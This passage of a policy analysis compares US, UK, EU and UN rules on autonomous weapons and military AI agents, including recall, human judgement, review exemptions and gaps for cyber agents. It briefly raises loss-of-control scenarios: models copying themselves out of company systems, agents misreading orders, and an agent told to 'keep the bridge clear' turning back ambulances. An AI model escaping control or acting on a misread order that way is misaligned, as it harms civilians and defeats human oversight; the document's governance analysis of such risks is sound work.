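The directive requires *operator-supervised* autonomous weapons to let a person intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Other autonomous weapons can comply without a working recall if they stay within their limits unaided. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, add that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither text specifies how long that may take, although the number of wrongful attacks depends on it.

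### Who has to approve a weapon

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. Two of them are always the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before service. They check the design or the test results, the controls, the protection against tampering and the legal review. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review.

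Many weapons are exempt from the senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected, does not need the review unless it also has an autonomous mode. Supervised defences that protect occupied bases and crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if they target equipment rather than people. Patriot, the system responsible for the shootdowns of 2003, would probably qualify for this exemption, though the testing rules would still apply to it. A review might not have prevented the shootdowns anyway, because nobody had acted on the warnings from training.

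In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what counts as an operator-selected target. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular tank formation. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected or selecting targets themselves.

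The directive's limits on such a group are also less vague than Just Security suggests, because they explicitly exclude a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. The scattered formation is a harder case because the operator chose a real group that then ceased to exist, leaving the order out of date. A short time limit on the selection would help more than a better definition.

The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each attack. It leaves the phrase undefined. According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a ship under missile attack may have no time for approval, but a standard that changes with the setting is hard for an outsider to enforce. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions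 Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review.

### Memorandum 11 and the missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but by early December there was no public sign of a new version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without publishing it.

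Trump justifies the memorandum's push for speed by arguing that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while rival states built autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. He also argues that AI can protect troops and spare civilians by making attacks more precise. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and requires AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct a system. It does not direct the Pentagon to drop any safeguard.

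*Defining Autonomy*, by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a more practical argument for autonomy. In Ukraine, a single strike by a small piloted drone typically takes three to six people, and most drones become useless when jamming cuts the link to their pilot. More autonomy would reduce both problems. The paper also argues against waiting, because Russia learns from every engagement. However, its evidence on Russia is inconsistent, as it states that nobody has yet fielded a drone with complete autonomy, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

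Within a week, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, objected to the deadline in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty update could weaken the reviews and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. If an accident happened on an ally's territory, the United States could also lose its bases in that country or its right to fly over it. That would give enemies a reason to cause an accident deliberately by deceiving a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. Gallego asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

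Gallego's point about deliberate accidents is strong, because an enemy can seek out the rare conditions in which a model fails. The Pentagon does not publish how long its reviews take or how many weapons it has rejected, so neither side can show whether the reviews were slowing anything down or how much time a looser rule would save. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because CSIS wants the armed forces to experiment with autonomy immediately, but in their own training and exercises, where a mistake would not hit an ally's town.

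The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This prevents a supplier from shutting down a system during a battle. It also removes an independent way to stop a malfunctioning agent, which matters for loss of control because the developer may be the first to notice that copies of its model are misbehaving. The Pentagon had already ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took coercive action against the company.

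The pressure for speed has continued. The Pentagon's 30 November memo assigns the new Autonomous Warfare Command to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly. Vincent reports that, according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the legislation the command needs.

### What Congress might add

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the Pentagon directive's review process into law. A law is much harder to change than a directive, which a presidential memorandum can reopen in three months. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would also require autonomous weapons to allow supervision, have a method of intervention or termination and include a fail-safe that restores manual control. These requirements address loss of control more directly than the directive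 does, but they could be difficult to apply to a weapon that an army wants because it works when the enemy has cut the radio link.

The draft bill would require weapons to keep records of target selection for investigators and create a central store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon would also have to report incidents and details of its safety testing to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But the bill, like the directive, does not specify what human judgment involves. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

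### Agents that plan, advise or attack networks

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. It therefore does not cover the ECHOTRIBBLE agents that the Army wants to send into enemy networks, although they may be the hardest agents to recall.

It is less clear whether the directive covers planning and advisory software. The directive counts pointing out targets to an operator as something a semi-autonomous weapon may do, so it covers that function inside a weapon. It probably does not cover a separate program that does the same job at headquarters, such as Maven, which helped US planners choose targets in Iran. According to Just Security, it is unclear where agents that plan operations and propose courses of action belong.

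CSIS would change the definition of an autonomous weapon system to include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a missile or is the software that commands one. This follows from the directive's existing definition, which depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. If one program assigns targets to a thousand drones, reviewing only the drones would miss that program.

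The new definition would still leave out two kinds of agent. It would not cover an agent that only recommends targets, even when a person approves a mistaken recommendation, because that agent does not engage targets unaided. It would also not cover cyber agents unless the Pentagon deleted a separate clause of the directive that excludes them. CSIS says its proposal would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction, but the proposed wording is narrower than that. A rule that broad would include an agent that plans supply routes, and three senior officials could not review every such program. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues instead that building human control into the weapons would achieve more than redefining them.

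The White House memorandum covers more systems than the directive, because it requires that people be able to monitor and correct every AI system in the national security agencies. It also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120 days. However, a general requirement that AI be controllable is much less specific than a rule that a cyber agent must stop or ask when it leaves its permitted area.

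### The UN talks

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft the text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process toward a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

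In 2023, the UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security attributes the slow progress toward a treaty partly to disagreement over how to define these weapons. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects are too unpredictable. Its proposal would allow other autonomous weapons within limits on their targets, area and duration, as long as people could step in and switch them off.

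In 2023 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed, with American and Russian consent, that states should where necessary limit the targets, duration, area and scale of an autonomous weapon's operation. The group's working draft, as it stood in 2025, went further. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and would prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and control as the law of war requires.

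A strict test of predictability would be very hard for an agent built on a language model to pass, because nobody can list every plan it might make. But a commander can sometimes predict the limits of an agent's effects without predicting its choices. For example, the bridge drone's fuel and missiles limit how far it can fly and how many attacks it can make. The experts will have to decide whether predicting those limits is enough. It probably shouldn't be enough in a crowded town, where a single wrong choice could kill dozens of people.

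The dispute over legal force matters because the Geneva talks work by consensus, so one government can block a treaty. A nonbinding text is more likely to include the states that are building these weapons. But Directive 3000.09 shows how weak a nonbinding commitment can be, because a president ordered it rewritten within 90 days. A treaty without the United States and Russia would be firmer, but it would not bind two of the armed forces that most need it.

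### British and European rules

British policy covers more kinds of agent than the US directive but has fewer specific requirements. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936: Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies to AI throughout British defence, from office software to weapons, so it covers agents that plan and advise. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Project teams must assess a system's ethical risks, refer the most serious to more senior officials and keep checking the system throughout its life.

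The policy applies five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, three of which roughly match the three categories of risk. *Reliability* requires a system to be demonstrably robust and secure, which addresses system faults. *Understanding* requires the relevant people to understand a system and its outputs, which would help them notice that an agent has misread an order. *Responsibility* requires clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. The other two principles cover AI's effects on people and the prevention of bias and harm.

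The British approach is better suited to agents that don't fit an existing category, because a team cannot avoid it by arguing that its software is not a weapon. However, it relies heavily on the team's own judgement of the risk. The US directive is easier to evade but stricter about the weapons it covers, because three named officials must verify a fixed list of points. Britain also opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase no more exact than the American one.

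The EU has the most explicit rules on loss of control, but they are for civilian AI. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that human supervisors can override their output and halt them in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. It also requires that supervisors be made aware of automation bias. For system faults, the Act mentions backups and fail-safe plans, and it requires protection against manipulated data and inputs designed to deceive a model.

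Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose. The voluntary code of practice that helps them comply lists loss of control, including temporary loss, as one of four such risks. Developers that sign the code must report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cases where a model copies itself out of the company's systems, within five days of learning of them.

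None of this applies to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act requires a stop button for some recruitment software but not for an army's armed drone. Member states insisted on this exclusion because defence is largely a national responsibility. If an army lends the bridge drone to a flood rescue service, the Act covers the rescue work but not the drone's later armed patrols. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to civilians in the EU still has to assess it for loss of control, even if an army buys it too. That helps a little, but the assessment will not cover what happens when the army connects the model to a weapon.

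### The best and worst covered categories

The rules cover system faults best. The American, British and European texts all require testing, and the US directive also requires retesting and monitoring in the field. The directive's definition of failure includes a working model used in conditions it cannot handle. The main gap is that a weapon can satisfy the directive without anyone stating how often it may attack the wrong target.

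To prevent loss of control, US rules require a weapon to stay within its limits of time and area, and the Senate draft would add a way to intervene. No equivalent rule covers US cyber agents. This is probably the most dangerous gap, because a cyber agent lacks a drone's physical limits and the EU's rules on loss of control do not apply to military systems.

The rules cover unintended directives least well. They deal reasonably well with forged orders, because cybersecurity standards already existed, and the US directive's time limits help with stale ones. But the Pentagon wrote the directive for weapons that receive settings and coordinates, and it does not require an agent to restate an order before acting on it, ask when the order is ambiguous or report an obstacle instead of working around it. An agent told to "keep the bridge clear" could turn back the ambulances even if it had passed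 every test of its sensors, encryption and off switch.
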